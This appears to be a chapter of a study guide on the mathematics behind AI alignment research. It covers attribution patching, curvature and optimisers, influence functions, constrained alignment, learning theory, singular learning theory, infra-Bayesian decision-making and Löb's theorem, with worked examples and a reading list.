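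### Estimating an effect from one gradient

Interpretability researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a model matter for a behaviour. They run the model on one prompt, replace one component's activation with its value from a contrasting prompt, and measure how much the output score changes. This takes a separate run for every component.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from a single backward pass. If the swap changes an activation a by δ, the estimated change in the score M is the dot product of the gradient with δ:

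M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the function as a straight line. It fails when the slope changes between the two activations. For f(a) = max(0, a − 1), moving a from 0 to 2 raises f by 1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimated change is 0. Moving a from 2 back to 0 lowers f by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimate is a fall of 2.

Attention can hide effects in the same way. Suppose a position has an attention weight of 0.001. By a rule of thumb in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), its score must rise by about ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 before the weight becomes large. That rise brings the weight to about 0.5, but a linear estimate from the starting gradient gives only 0.008.

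*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports the most systematic measurements. It compares the estimates with exact patching for 14 combinations of model and task, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. It was 15 to 22 per cent when the model had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to, and 42 to 69 per cent when it had to complete a fact. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

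The natural remedy is to add the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A program can compute this term with two backward passes, without storing H. For Llama-3.1-8B on the task with two people, the correction reduced the error from 20 to 8 per cent, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5 per cent. On factual completion, the five-step version only reduced the error from 53 to 49 per cent. In one case, a single correction step overshot and more than doubled the error. The correction would not help with max(0, a − 1), because the second derivative at 0 is also 0.

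Another remedy is to average the gradient at several points along the way, which is a numerical integral. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the midpoints of equal steps. For the move from 0 to 2 in four steps, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, with gradients of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The average gradient times the distance is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the exact answer.

Researchers can also measure a few components exactly and use the results to adjust the estimates for the rest. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2. The errors on a prompt also tended to have the same sign, so shifting the unmeasured estimates by the median error of a small sample reduced the average error by up to 26 per cent. Reusing corrections from earlier prompts is riskier,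 and in one setting it raised the error of average effects by 52 per cent.

Attribution patching is good enough to shortlist components in many language models. On GPT-2's best-studied task, it found 95 per cent of the 20 most important attention heads. It does not always work on new kinds of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in one robot-control model (r = 0.089). Anyone making a claim about a particular component should therefore patch it exactly.

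### Curvature, momentum and Adam

The Hessian also explains why training can be slow or unstable. Consider a bowl that is 100 times as steeply curved in one direction as in the other:

f(x, y) = (x² + 100y²)/2

Its gradient is (x, 100y), and its Hessian is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 100). Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 100η at each step. With η = 0.021, y is multiplied by −1.1, so it changes sign at every step and is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Gradient descent diverges at any rate above 0.02. At the best rate, about 0.0198, both coordinates shrink by only 2 per cent per step, and reducing them to a hundredth of their starting values takes about 230 steps.

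The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100. For a bowl in any orientation, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which is one reason to learn about eigenvalues.

Momentum keeps a running sum z of past gradients and moves along that instead:

z ← βz + ∇f, then w ← w − ηz

Successive gradients largely cancel in the steep direction, where they point opposite ways, and accumulate in the shallow one. *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best possible rates for bowls of this kind. Gradient descent multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step, and momentum by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) in the long run. For κ = 100 these factors are 0.98 and 0.82, so reducing the error a hundredfold takes roughly 230 steps with gradient descent and 23 with momentum.

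Most language-model training uses some form of Adam. For each weight, this optimiser keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. At the point (1, 1) the bowl's gradient is (1, 100), but Adam's first step moves both coordinates by the same amount. This works well here because the bowl's axes match the coordinates. If we rotate the bowl by 45 degrees, its Hessian has rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5), and scaling each coordinate separately no longer helps. Plain gradient descent behaves the same in either orientation. Because Adam depends on the choice of coordinates, interpretability researchers suspect that it causes the extreme values in a few coordinates of the residual stream.

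A network's curvature changes as it trains, but the bowl's stability limit still applies. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how, for much of training, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian hovers around 2/η, the value above which gradient descent on a bowl diverges. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) compared many optimisers on a single problem and found that the choice of optimiser mattered only near this limit.

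### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model would differ if one example had been left out of its training data. Researchers use it to investigate which documents led a model to learn a fact or an unwanted behaviour, because retraining the model without each document in turn would take too much compute.

The derivation in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model trained to a minimum of its average loss, where the gradients of all N examples add up to zero. Removing example z upsets the balance, and the parameters must move until the remaining gradients cancel again. The Hessian gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move, so its inverse gives the move required:

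change in θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The average of 0, 2 and 10 is a simple test of the formula. The average is the θ that minimises the mean of ½(θ − z)², so θ = 4 and the second derivative is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes θ by −6/3 = −2. The average without the 10 is 1, so the actual change is −3. The formula is off because it divides by N instead of N − 1, and this error almost disappears in a large data set.

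Researchers take the dot product of this change with the gradient of a particular output's loss to get the effect on that output. The inverse Hessian matters because parameters move furthest in shallow directions. In the bowl above, H⁻¹ turns a gradient of (1, 1) into (1, 0.01).

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions. Developers rarely train them all the way to a minimum, and some directions have zero or negative curvature, so H may have no inverse. The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant to every eigenvalue. But *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains that such fixes change what the formula measures, which is no longer exactly the effect of removing an example.

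The Hessian is also far too large to store. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries. A method called K-FAC replaces it with two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, with about 10 million entries in total. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) explains that the method treats inputs and gradients as independent. A refinement, EK-FAC, keeps the same eigenvectors but corrects the eigenvalues. Both methods usually ignore interactions between layers.

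Hong and colleagues tested whether these shortcuts matter by retraining small handwritten-digit classifiers about 5,000 times per setting. More accurate Hessians consistently gave better influence scores, and EK-FAC did better than K-FAC. Because the networks were so small, these results are weak evidence of how large the difference would be in a language model.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of influence functions on language models. They trained one model on the full data and a second on the same data without any sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then kept the test questions that only the first model got right. They checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. For the pattern in "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained it. The best result was 30 per cent for reflexives such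 as "himself" and 35 per cent for facts. An ordinary keyword search scored 100 per cent on reflexives. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and a version that ignored curvature was the weakest.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still related to the question. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The scores are therefore a reasonable way to find candidates, but only retraining can confirm that a document caused a behaviour. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which proposes an alternative that avoids the Hessian, also reports that repeating an EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different scores.

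### What carries over from convex optimisation

A function is convex, like a bowl, if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and textbooks include proofs of how fast various algorithms approach it.

This guarantee fails even for tiny neural networks. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has two hidden units and outputs exactly x. Swapping the units gives different weights but the same function. Averaging the two sets of weights makes every weight 0, so the network always outputs 0. If the correct output is x, the two original sets of weights have zero loss, but their average does not.

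Lagrange multipliers and duality are still useful, because some alignment problems are convex when written in terms of probabilities instead of weights. Suppose a developer wants the best KL-penalised policy whose expected harm stays within a limit. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty, so the policy maximises reward minus λ times harm, with the same KL penalty. In the earlier example of two answers with equal reference probabilities, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the best policy gave the first answer a probability of 0.73. Suppose the first answer also has a harm of 1 and the second has none. To keep expected harm at 0.6, the first answer's net reward 1 − λ must equal ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, so λ ≈ 0.59. λ is also the rate at which the objective would improve if the developer relaxed the limit.

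Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this to choose among a frozen model's answers. Duality reduces a search over all policies to a search for one number, λ, which they call a "shadow price for harmfulness". Raising λ never raises expected harm, so binary search finds the right value. The theory applies to methods that choose between complete answers, but the same λ is only a sensible guess for methods that adjust one token at a time.

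The guarantees weaken when developers train a network's weights. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, note that the problem is concave (the equivalent of convex for maximisation) over all distributions, but not in the network's parameters. Updating the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating a constraint, in turn can also make them circle the solution. In the simplest example, one player changes x to raise xy while the other changes y to lower it. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, each step moves them about 0.5 per cent further from the solution at (0, 0). The average of all the steps may still be good, but developers deploy the last model. Li and colleagues propose a method that damps the circling, and prove that with a real network it gets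 close to the optimum but may not reach it.

There is good evidence that convex theory can guide the choice of learning-rate schedules for neural networks, although *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) says it provides no guidance. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025), Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues found that a bound for convex problems closely matched the shape of real loss curves, including the sudden improvement when the learning rate falls at the end of training. They also used the bound to choose learning rates for extending the training of models with 124 and 210 million parameters. The gain was equivalent to about 6 or 7 per cent more training. They cannot explain why the theory works, and it describes plain gradient descent on random examples, whereas they trained their language models with a variant of Adam.

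Part of the reason may be that the loss surface looks almost convex locally during training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports little negative curvature along the path of training, although earlier work found that a straight line from early to final weights can cross regions of high loss. This makes the chapters on conditioning, Lagrange multipliers and duality worth reading for self-study. A full course in convex optimisation, with its many convergence proofs and specialised solvers, can wait until a project requires it.

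### What level each topic needs, and what to skip

The levels below separate people who apply published methods from people who change them or invent new ones.

| Topic | To apply methods | To develop methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule and backpropagation | Use | Derive |
| Log-derivative identity and baselines | Recognise | Derive |
| First-order approximation | Use | Derive |
| Hessian and conditioning | Recognise | Derive |
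| Momentum and Adam | Use | Use |
| Influence functions | Use | Derive |
| Lagrange multipliers and duality | Recognise | Derive |
| Convergence proofs for convex problems | None | Recognise |
| Curl, divergence and surface integrals | None | None |
| Integration by substitution and by parts | Recognise | Use |

None of the methods above uses curl, divergence or surface integrals, which fill much of the second half of a standard multivariable calculus course. (KL divergence is unrelated to the divergence taught there.) Most first-year integration techniques, such as trigonometric substitution and partial fractions, are also unnecessary. Alignment researchers mostly meet integrals as expectations, which they estimate by averaging samples, or as sums of small steps, like the one that repaired attribution patching.

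## Learning theory and the theory of agents

Researchers in interpretability, training and evaluation mostly produce methods or measurements, so they can often use a formula without proving it. Work in learning theory and the theory of agents usually produces theorems. A researcher there must be able to derive known results in order to see what happens when an assumption changes, and must eventually prove new ones. The theorems draw on so many branches of mathematics that nobody learns them all beforehand, so theory programmes tend to stress mathematical maturity over particular topics.

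### How many examples are enough

A learner chooses from a finite set H of hypotheses, each a rule that gives every input a label. Suppose one of these hypotheses is always correct. The learner sees n random examples with their correct labels, then picks any hypothesis that labels all the examples correctly.

Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and n independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any bad hypothesis survives is at most |H| e^(−εn). Keeping this chance below δ requires

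n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With 1,000 hypotheses, an allowed error of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula gives 100 examples. With a million hypotheses it gives 169, because the size of H enters the formula only as a logarithm.

For neural networks, even the logarithm is very large. A network with 1.5 million parameters of 32 bits each takes up 48 million bits, so there are at most 2 to the power 48,000,000 such networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is 33.3 million. The formula gives about 3.3 billion examples for an allowed error of 1 per cent, and 333 million for 10 per cent. Yet networks of this size learn to classify photographs from 50,000 labelled images.

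This is consistent with the theorem, which shows that 3.3 billion examples are enough but does not show that fewer will fail. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the learner picks, from the hypotheses that fit the data, the one that predicts new examples worst. But the calculation shows that counting parameters cannot explain why these networks work. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, cites an experiment that gives stronger evidence for this. When experimenters replace the labels with random noise, large networks can still reach zero training error. The networks have the same number of parameters with either set of labels, but only those trained on real labels predict anything about new images.

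The proof itself suggests an improvement. It divides the risk δ equally among the hypotheses, but one could instead give each hypothesis h its own share P(h), as long as the shares add up to 1 and do not depend on the data. The same steps then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any h that fits all n examples has

error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / n

Equal shares give the original bound. With unequal shares, a hypothesis with a large share needs fewer examples. For 50,000 examples and an error of 1 per cent, ln(1/P(h)) can be at most about 497, which corresponds to a description of about 717 bits. The bound doesn't explain why training would find functions that have a large share. Singular learning theory starts from the fact that some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others.

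### Two models with two weights

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner updates a prior distribution over all possible sets of weights into a posterior distribution, rather than settling on one set. A solution surrounded by many others that are almost as good can therefore receive a lot of posterior probability.

Consider two models for a task in which the correct output is always 0. The first has two inputs and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The second has one input, which it multiplies by two weights in turn, so it outputs w₁w₂x. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared errors are

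K₁ = w₁² + w₂² and K₂ = w₁²w₂²

K₁ is zero only when both weights are zero. K₂ is zero when either weight is, so its perfect solutions form a cross.

Let each weight range from −1 to 1. K₁ is below 0.0001 inside a circle of radius 0.01, which has an area of about 0.0003. For K₂ the condition is that w₁w₂ has a size below 0.01. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, any w₂ will do if w₁ is below 0.01, and otherwise w₂ must be below 0.01/w₁. The area of this part is

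0.01 + ∫ (0.01/w₁) dw₁ = 0.01 × (1 + ln 100) ≈ 0.056

where the integral runs from 0.01 to 1. The four quarters together have an area of about 0.22, roughly 700 times that of the circle.

The same calculation for any small error ε gives

V₁(ε) = πε and V₂(ε) = 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The learning coefficient, λ, is the power of ε in such a formula. It is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second. In general, the volume behaves like a constant times ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1), where m is the multiplicity. The multiplicity is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second, which is why V₂ contains a logarithm. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, V₁ shrinks by a factor of 100 but V₂ only by a factor of about 7.

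Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, explains in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that when the error is a sum of squares, the coefficient is half the number of squares. A model with ten parameters whose error uses only eight squares has a coefficient of 4, because two directions are free. Classical statistics assumes there are no free directions, so a model with d parameters always has a coefficient of d/2. Neural networks do have free directions. For example, doubling the weights into a unit of the form max(0, z) and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged.

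### The free-energy formula

The free energy of a Bayesian model is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the data, averaged over the prior. A lower value means that the model as a whole predicted the data better. If K(w) is the expected loss of weights w above the minimum and φ(w) is the prior density, then leaving out the randomness of the sample gives

F = −ln ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

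The integral depends only on how much prior volume lies at each level of loss. If the volume with K below t is ct^λ, the integral becomes

∫ n e^(−nt) ct^λ dt = C n^(−λ)

for some constant C, so F is λ ln n plus a constant. A multiplicity above 1 subtracts a smaller term. Watanabe proved that, under technical conditions, the randomness of real data adds only a bounded amount. In Levine's statement of the theorem, the full formula is

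Fₙ = nSₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

where Sₙ is the average loss that the true distribution would have on the sample. For n = 10,000 and a uniform prior over the square, direct integration gives F ≈ 9.5 for K₁ and 3.0 for K₂. Both models have two parameters, but the second pays less than a third as much for its complexity. The same coefficient determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data, since the expected KL divergence between the truth and its predictions is about λ/n.

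The formula also predicts sudden changes during learning. Each region of weights has its own local learning coefficient, measured around the best solution in that region. Suppose one region has a coefficient of 10, while another has a coefficient of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.001 per example. The second has the lower free energy once 0.001n exceeds 40 ln n, at about 527,000 examples. At that point, the learner's preference switches from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* calls this jump a phase transition, by analogy with physics.

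### Estimating the coefficient

The volume of a region in a billion dimensions is impossible to measure directly, but sampling gives the coefficient in another way. Write Z(t) for the integral of e^(−tK)φ, which is roughly Ct^(−λ). If one draws weights with a density proportional to e^(−tK)φ, their average K is −d(ln Z)/dt = λ/t. It follows that

λ ≈ t × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss of the trained model)

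Researchers usually set t to n/ln n. They draw the samples by running gradient descent with random noise at each step and a pull towards the trained weights, which keeps the samples nearby. Timaeus publishes devinterp, a Python package for this, with documentation and introductory notebooks. A person who can train a small network and understands the formula above can run it, so estimation is mostly at the second level (use).

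Judging whether to believe the result is harder. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, work out what the estimator returns when the loss is a simple bowl. A direction with curvature μ should contribute 1/2, but it contributes

½ × sμ / (1 + sμ)

where s depends on t and on the strength of the pull. When sμ is 10 the contribution is 0.45, when it is 1 the contribution is 0.25, and when it is 0.1 the contribution is only 0.05. The user's settings therefore decide how steep a direction must be to count. The true coefficient has no such dependence. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that it stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

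*From Global to Local* (2025) tests several samplers on deep linear networks, for which the true coefficients are known. It measures their errors at different step sizes and how often they rank two networks correctly, since many applications only need relative changes. The estimates varied more from run to run at especially degenerate solutions, which have more free directions than usual. Deep linear networks are a good place for a newcomer to start, because estimates can be checked against the true coefficients.

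### Proving what the coefficient is

An exact calculation requires algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The method is to change variables until the error is a product of powers, apart from a factor that is never zero. Suppose the new variable uᵢ appears in the error with power kᵢ, and in the Jacobian (the factor by which the change of variables scales areas) with power hᵢ. The coefficient is then the smallest value of

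(hᵢ + 1) / kᵢ

The error w₁²w₂² is already a product of powers, so it needs no change of variables. Both variables have k = 2 and h = 0, so each gives 1/2. The multiplicity is 2 because two variables reach the minimum. For w₁² + w₂², substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the error into u²(1 + v²). The Jacobian is u, so the coefficient is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Both answers agree with the areas.

Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of variables always exists for functions of this kind, but finding one is notoriously difficult. The first algorithm that gives the exact local coefficient for every polynomial in two variables appeared only in August 2026. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) applies it to small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer, and finds that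 adding layers can lower the effective complexity. The paper also notes that the usual sampling method has no theoretical guarantee of convergence, so exact answers are useful for calibrating it.

For larger models, mathematicians often prove bounds instead. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends an earlier formula that did not apply at singular points. At these points, such as the centre of the cross above, the set of perfect solutions is not a smooth curve or surface. Proving results like these requires the fourth level in a subject that someone running the software may never study.

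LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* page lists Watanabe's two textbooks and a series of introductory posts that Liam Carroll wrote in 2023. The posts are the easier place to start. The older textbook, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, is for readers who want to follow the proofs.

### What the estimates have shown in language models

There is some evidence that the estimates measure a real kind of complexity. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, reasoned that coarsely rounding a model's weights should do little harm if many nearby settings work equally well. They tested this on the open Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, by reducing the number of values a weight could take until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values needed rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

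This evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other. Urdshals and colleagues call the result an independent check on the estimates, but they also say the estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true values.

Other researchers use the same sampling to work out which data shape which parts of a model. They calculate a susceptibility, which is the rate at which some average over the posterior changes when the training data contain slightly more of one kind of example. Increasing an example's weight makes sampled models with a high loss on it less likely, so the susceptibility is minus the covariance between the quantity of interest and the example's loss relative to the overall loss. (The covariance of two quantities is the average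 product of their deviations from their means.)

*Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to separate known groups of attention heads in a 3-million-parameter model, and named sampling quality as its main limitation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of responses in a 14-million-parameter model. About half matched features that sparse autoencoders had found, which suggests that the method detects real structure, but the other half could be discoveries or artefacts.

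The calculation can also run in reverse, from a desired change in the model to a change in the data. *Patterning* (2026) introduced this idea using small transformers and synthetic tasks. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied it to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. After the model was retrained on the same examples, weighted differently, its accuracy on questions where style pointed to the wrong answer rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent. Wang, Donoway and Murfet work at Resolution, which researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team formed in 2026.

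Its accuracy on questions where style pointed to the right answer fell by almost as much, from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent, so overall accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this from a model that relies less on style. But the researchers had chosen the weights using losses on the same benchmark, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. A finer version gained 1.7 points overall on the first benchmark and lost 4.3 on the second. The intervention also made the model much worse at recognising when it should answer a sensitive question. The researchers traced this side effect to a small class of training examples and confirmed the cause by experiment, which is perhaps the more useful result for alignment.

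The most demanding test so far is by Ji and colleagues. They first used interventions to find 26 components that help Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, match opening and closing brackets. They then ranked all 144 of the model's components by the geometry around each one and by the effect of removing it. In the fully trained model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64, but this fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets.

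They also raise two problems with the method. At this scale, the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size, so it measures models that no longer make the same predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this leaves the samples with almost no information about the loss. When Ji and colleagues restricted the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, ordinary curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and the next correction was typically about 0.03 per cent of it. The estimator therefore added almost nothing there to what a careful study of the Hessian would show. These results come from one model and one artificial task, but they are reason enough to check for both problems when starting a project with these tools.

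### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning, but developers train neural networks by gradient descent. Levine calls the connection between the two a central open question. In the 2024 interview, Murfet said that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent had no rigorous justification, although small language models seemed to develop in stages, as the theory would suggest.

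The two-weight model shows what a theory of gradient descent can look like. Suppose the correct output is now sx, so that the weights must reach w₁w₂ = s. Let both weights start at the same small value, and write a for their product. If the loss is ½(s − a)² and the steps are very small, the chain rule gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

At first a is close to 0, so it barely changes. Starting from 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 3.5 if s = 1, and at time 6.2 if s = 0.5. A network with many such pairs therefore learns the strongest patterns first, and its loss falls in steps. Levine asks readers to prove or disprove that a suitable version of the learning coefficient rises at each step. They first have to define that version, because the usual definition assumes a minimum, and between steps the network is near points from which the loss can still fall.

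Even a complete account of how the two are connected would not show that training finds the function its developers want. If the weights can have any size, w₁w₂x and (1 + w₁w₂)x can express the same functions. In both models, the settings where w₁ or w₂ is 0 form a cross through the origin, but on that cross the first model outputs 0 and the second outputs x. Which function gets the extra volume therefore depends on how the model is written. Levine makes the same point about safety, that the theory does not show that the favoured solution is the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that happens to work on the training data.

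### Deciding with a set of probabilities

The sample-size bound and Watanabe's theorem, as stated above, both assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. An agent in the real world cannot expect this, because the world is more complicated than any hypothesis the agent could store and includes the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda addresses this problem with infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. The set describes what the agent knows and leaves the rest open.

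Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain, p, is between 0.2 and 0.7. Taking an umbrella is worth 0.5 in any weather. Going without is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so its expected value is 1 − p. The worst-case rule chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Without an umbrella, the lowest value is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the umbrella. An agent that uses the midpoint of the range, 0.45, expects 0.55 without an umbrella and leaves the umbrella at home.

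The worst-case agent behaves differently from one that simply thinks rain is more likely. If it is offered a third option, a bet worth 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, the bet's lowest expected value is 0.2, so the agent prefers the umbrella to this option too. No single probability p of rain could produce both preferences, because the first requires 1 − p < 0.5 and the second requires p < 0.5.

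This behaviour violates an assumption of the usual argument for maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. One of the axioms, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. The agent prefers the umbrella to going without. But a fair coin flip between going without and betting on rain has an expected value of 0.5 whatever the chance of rain, while a fair coin flip between the umbrella and the bet has a worst-case expected value of 0.35, so the agent now prefers the mixture that includes going without. People disagree about whether this is a defect of the rule or a reason to reject the axiom.

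A cautious agent could instead minimise its largest regret, where regret is the difference between the best available expected value and the one the agent gets. The regret of taking the umbrella is largest when the chance of rain is 0.2, where it reaches 0.3. The regret of going without is largest when the chance is 0.7, where it reaches 0.2. This agent would therefore leave the umbrella at home. Much of the learning theory that Kosoy builds on consists of proofs that an agent's regret grows slowly as it gains experience.

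An observer can infer an agent's beliefs from choices like these. Suppose someone gradually lowers the value of the umbrella. An agent that believes the chance of rain is 0.45 will go without it once the value drops below 0.55, and will prefer the bet on rain to the umbrella once the value drops below 0.45. Both switches imply a probability of 0.45. The worst-case agent switches at 0.3 and 0.2, which imply probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the two ends of its range.

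Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this method into a theorem, which Levine describes. Their agent faces many altered versions of an environment, and the observer knows the agent's goal. If the agent does nearly as well as possible in all of them, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its goal. The theorem covers only decisions that do not change those parts of the environment. It does not establish how the agent stores this model, or whether it has one internally. The proof mainly uses probability and causal diagrams, so a student could learn it without having studied much logic.

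### Kosoy's reading list

Kosoy has published a self-study list for people who want to understand or contribute to her agenda, and she uses it with the people she mentors at MATS. It names more than a dozen advanced textbooks, but she selects only certain chapters from most of them.

| Subject | Text | Selected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Computational complexity | Goldreich | Chapters 1, 2, 5 and 10 |
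| Lambda calculus (a formal model of computation) | Hindley | None specified |
| Tree automata (simple machines that process branching structures) | Comon and colleagues | Mostly chapter 1 |
| Functional analysis | Kreyszig | Chapters 1 to 4 |
| Probability | Durrett | Chapters 4 to 6 |
| Information theory | Cover and Thomas | Chapter 2 |
| Game theory | Karlin and Peres | None specified |
| Category theory | Mac Lane | Parts I, III, IV and VI |
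| Statistical learning theory | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | Part I and chapter 21 |
| Computational learning theory | Kearns and Vazirani | Chapter 8 |
| Markov decision processes | Feinberg and Shwartz; Russell and Norvig | Chapters 1 to 3; chapter 17 |
| Bandits (repeated choices with unknown rewards) | Lattimore and Szepesvári | Parts II, III, V and VIII |
| Prediction and games | Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi | Mostly chapter 7 |
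| Universal artificial intelligence | Hutter | The book, or a shorter paper from 2000 |
| Reinforcement learning theory | Agarwal and colleagues | The book, plus lectures and six papers |
| Agent foundations | Yudkowsky and Soares | One paper, on decision theory |

Kosoy warns that some entries may not be the best sources and that she has not read all of them from cover to cover. The list includes no introductory linear algebra or calculus, presumably because her readers already know both. It is also specific to her agenda, so someone who wants to work on singular learning theory would find little algebraic geometry in it.

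A student does not have to read it from top to bottom. Part I of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is a good place to begin because it includes the bound for finite sets of hypotheses, and students can quickly find out from its exercises whether they can write proofs. Kosoy values experience proving theorems above knowledge of these subjects, so working through a few chapters and all their exercises is probably better preparation than reading many chapters without doing the exercises.

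### Where logic, computability and fixed points come in

The theory of agents uses logic when agents reason about reasoning, including their own. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. A 2014 theorem shows that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

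The proof relies on Löb's theorem. Write □φ for the statement that φ has a proof in some formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. Löb's theorem says that if the system proves □φ → φ, then it also proves φ. The argument has four steps:

- There is a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. It says, in effect, "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
- If ψ has a proof, then □ψ → φ has one too. The system can also check the proof of ψ, which proves □ψ. Together these prove φ, so □ψ → □φ.
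- Combining this with the assumption □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ.
- That is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ. It can therefore prove □ψ, and φ follows.

Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If φ has a proof, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, and the system can verify this from their code. The system therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ.

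Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do, shows why FairBot is not yet a working program. Its search may never end, and no program can tell in every case whether another program will stop. In 2019, Andrew Critch published a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. In 2026, an AI model checking an open problem for Levine found a gap in Critch's proof. Noticing such gaps is part of mathematical maturity, but this one had been in print for seven years. Critch corrected one of the assumptions, and other researchers proved a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

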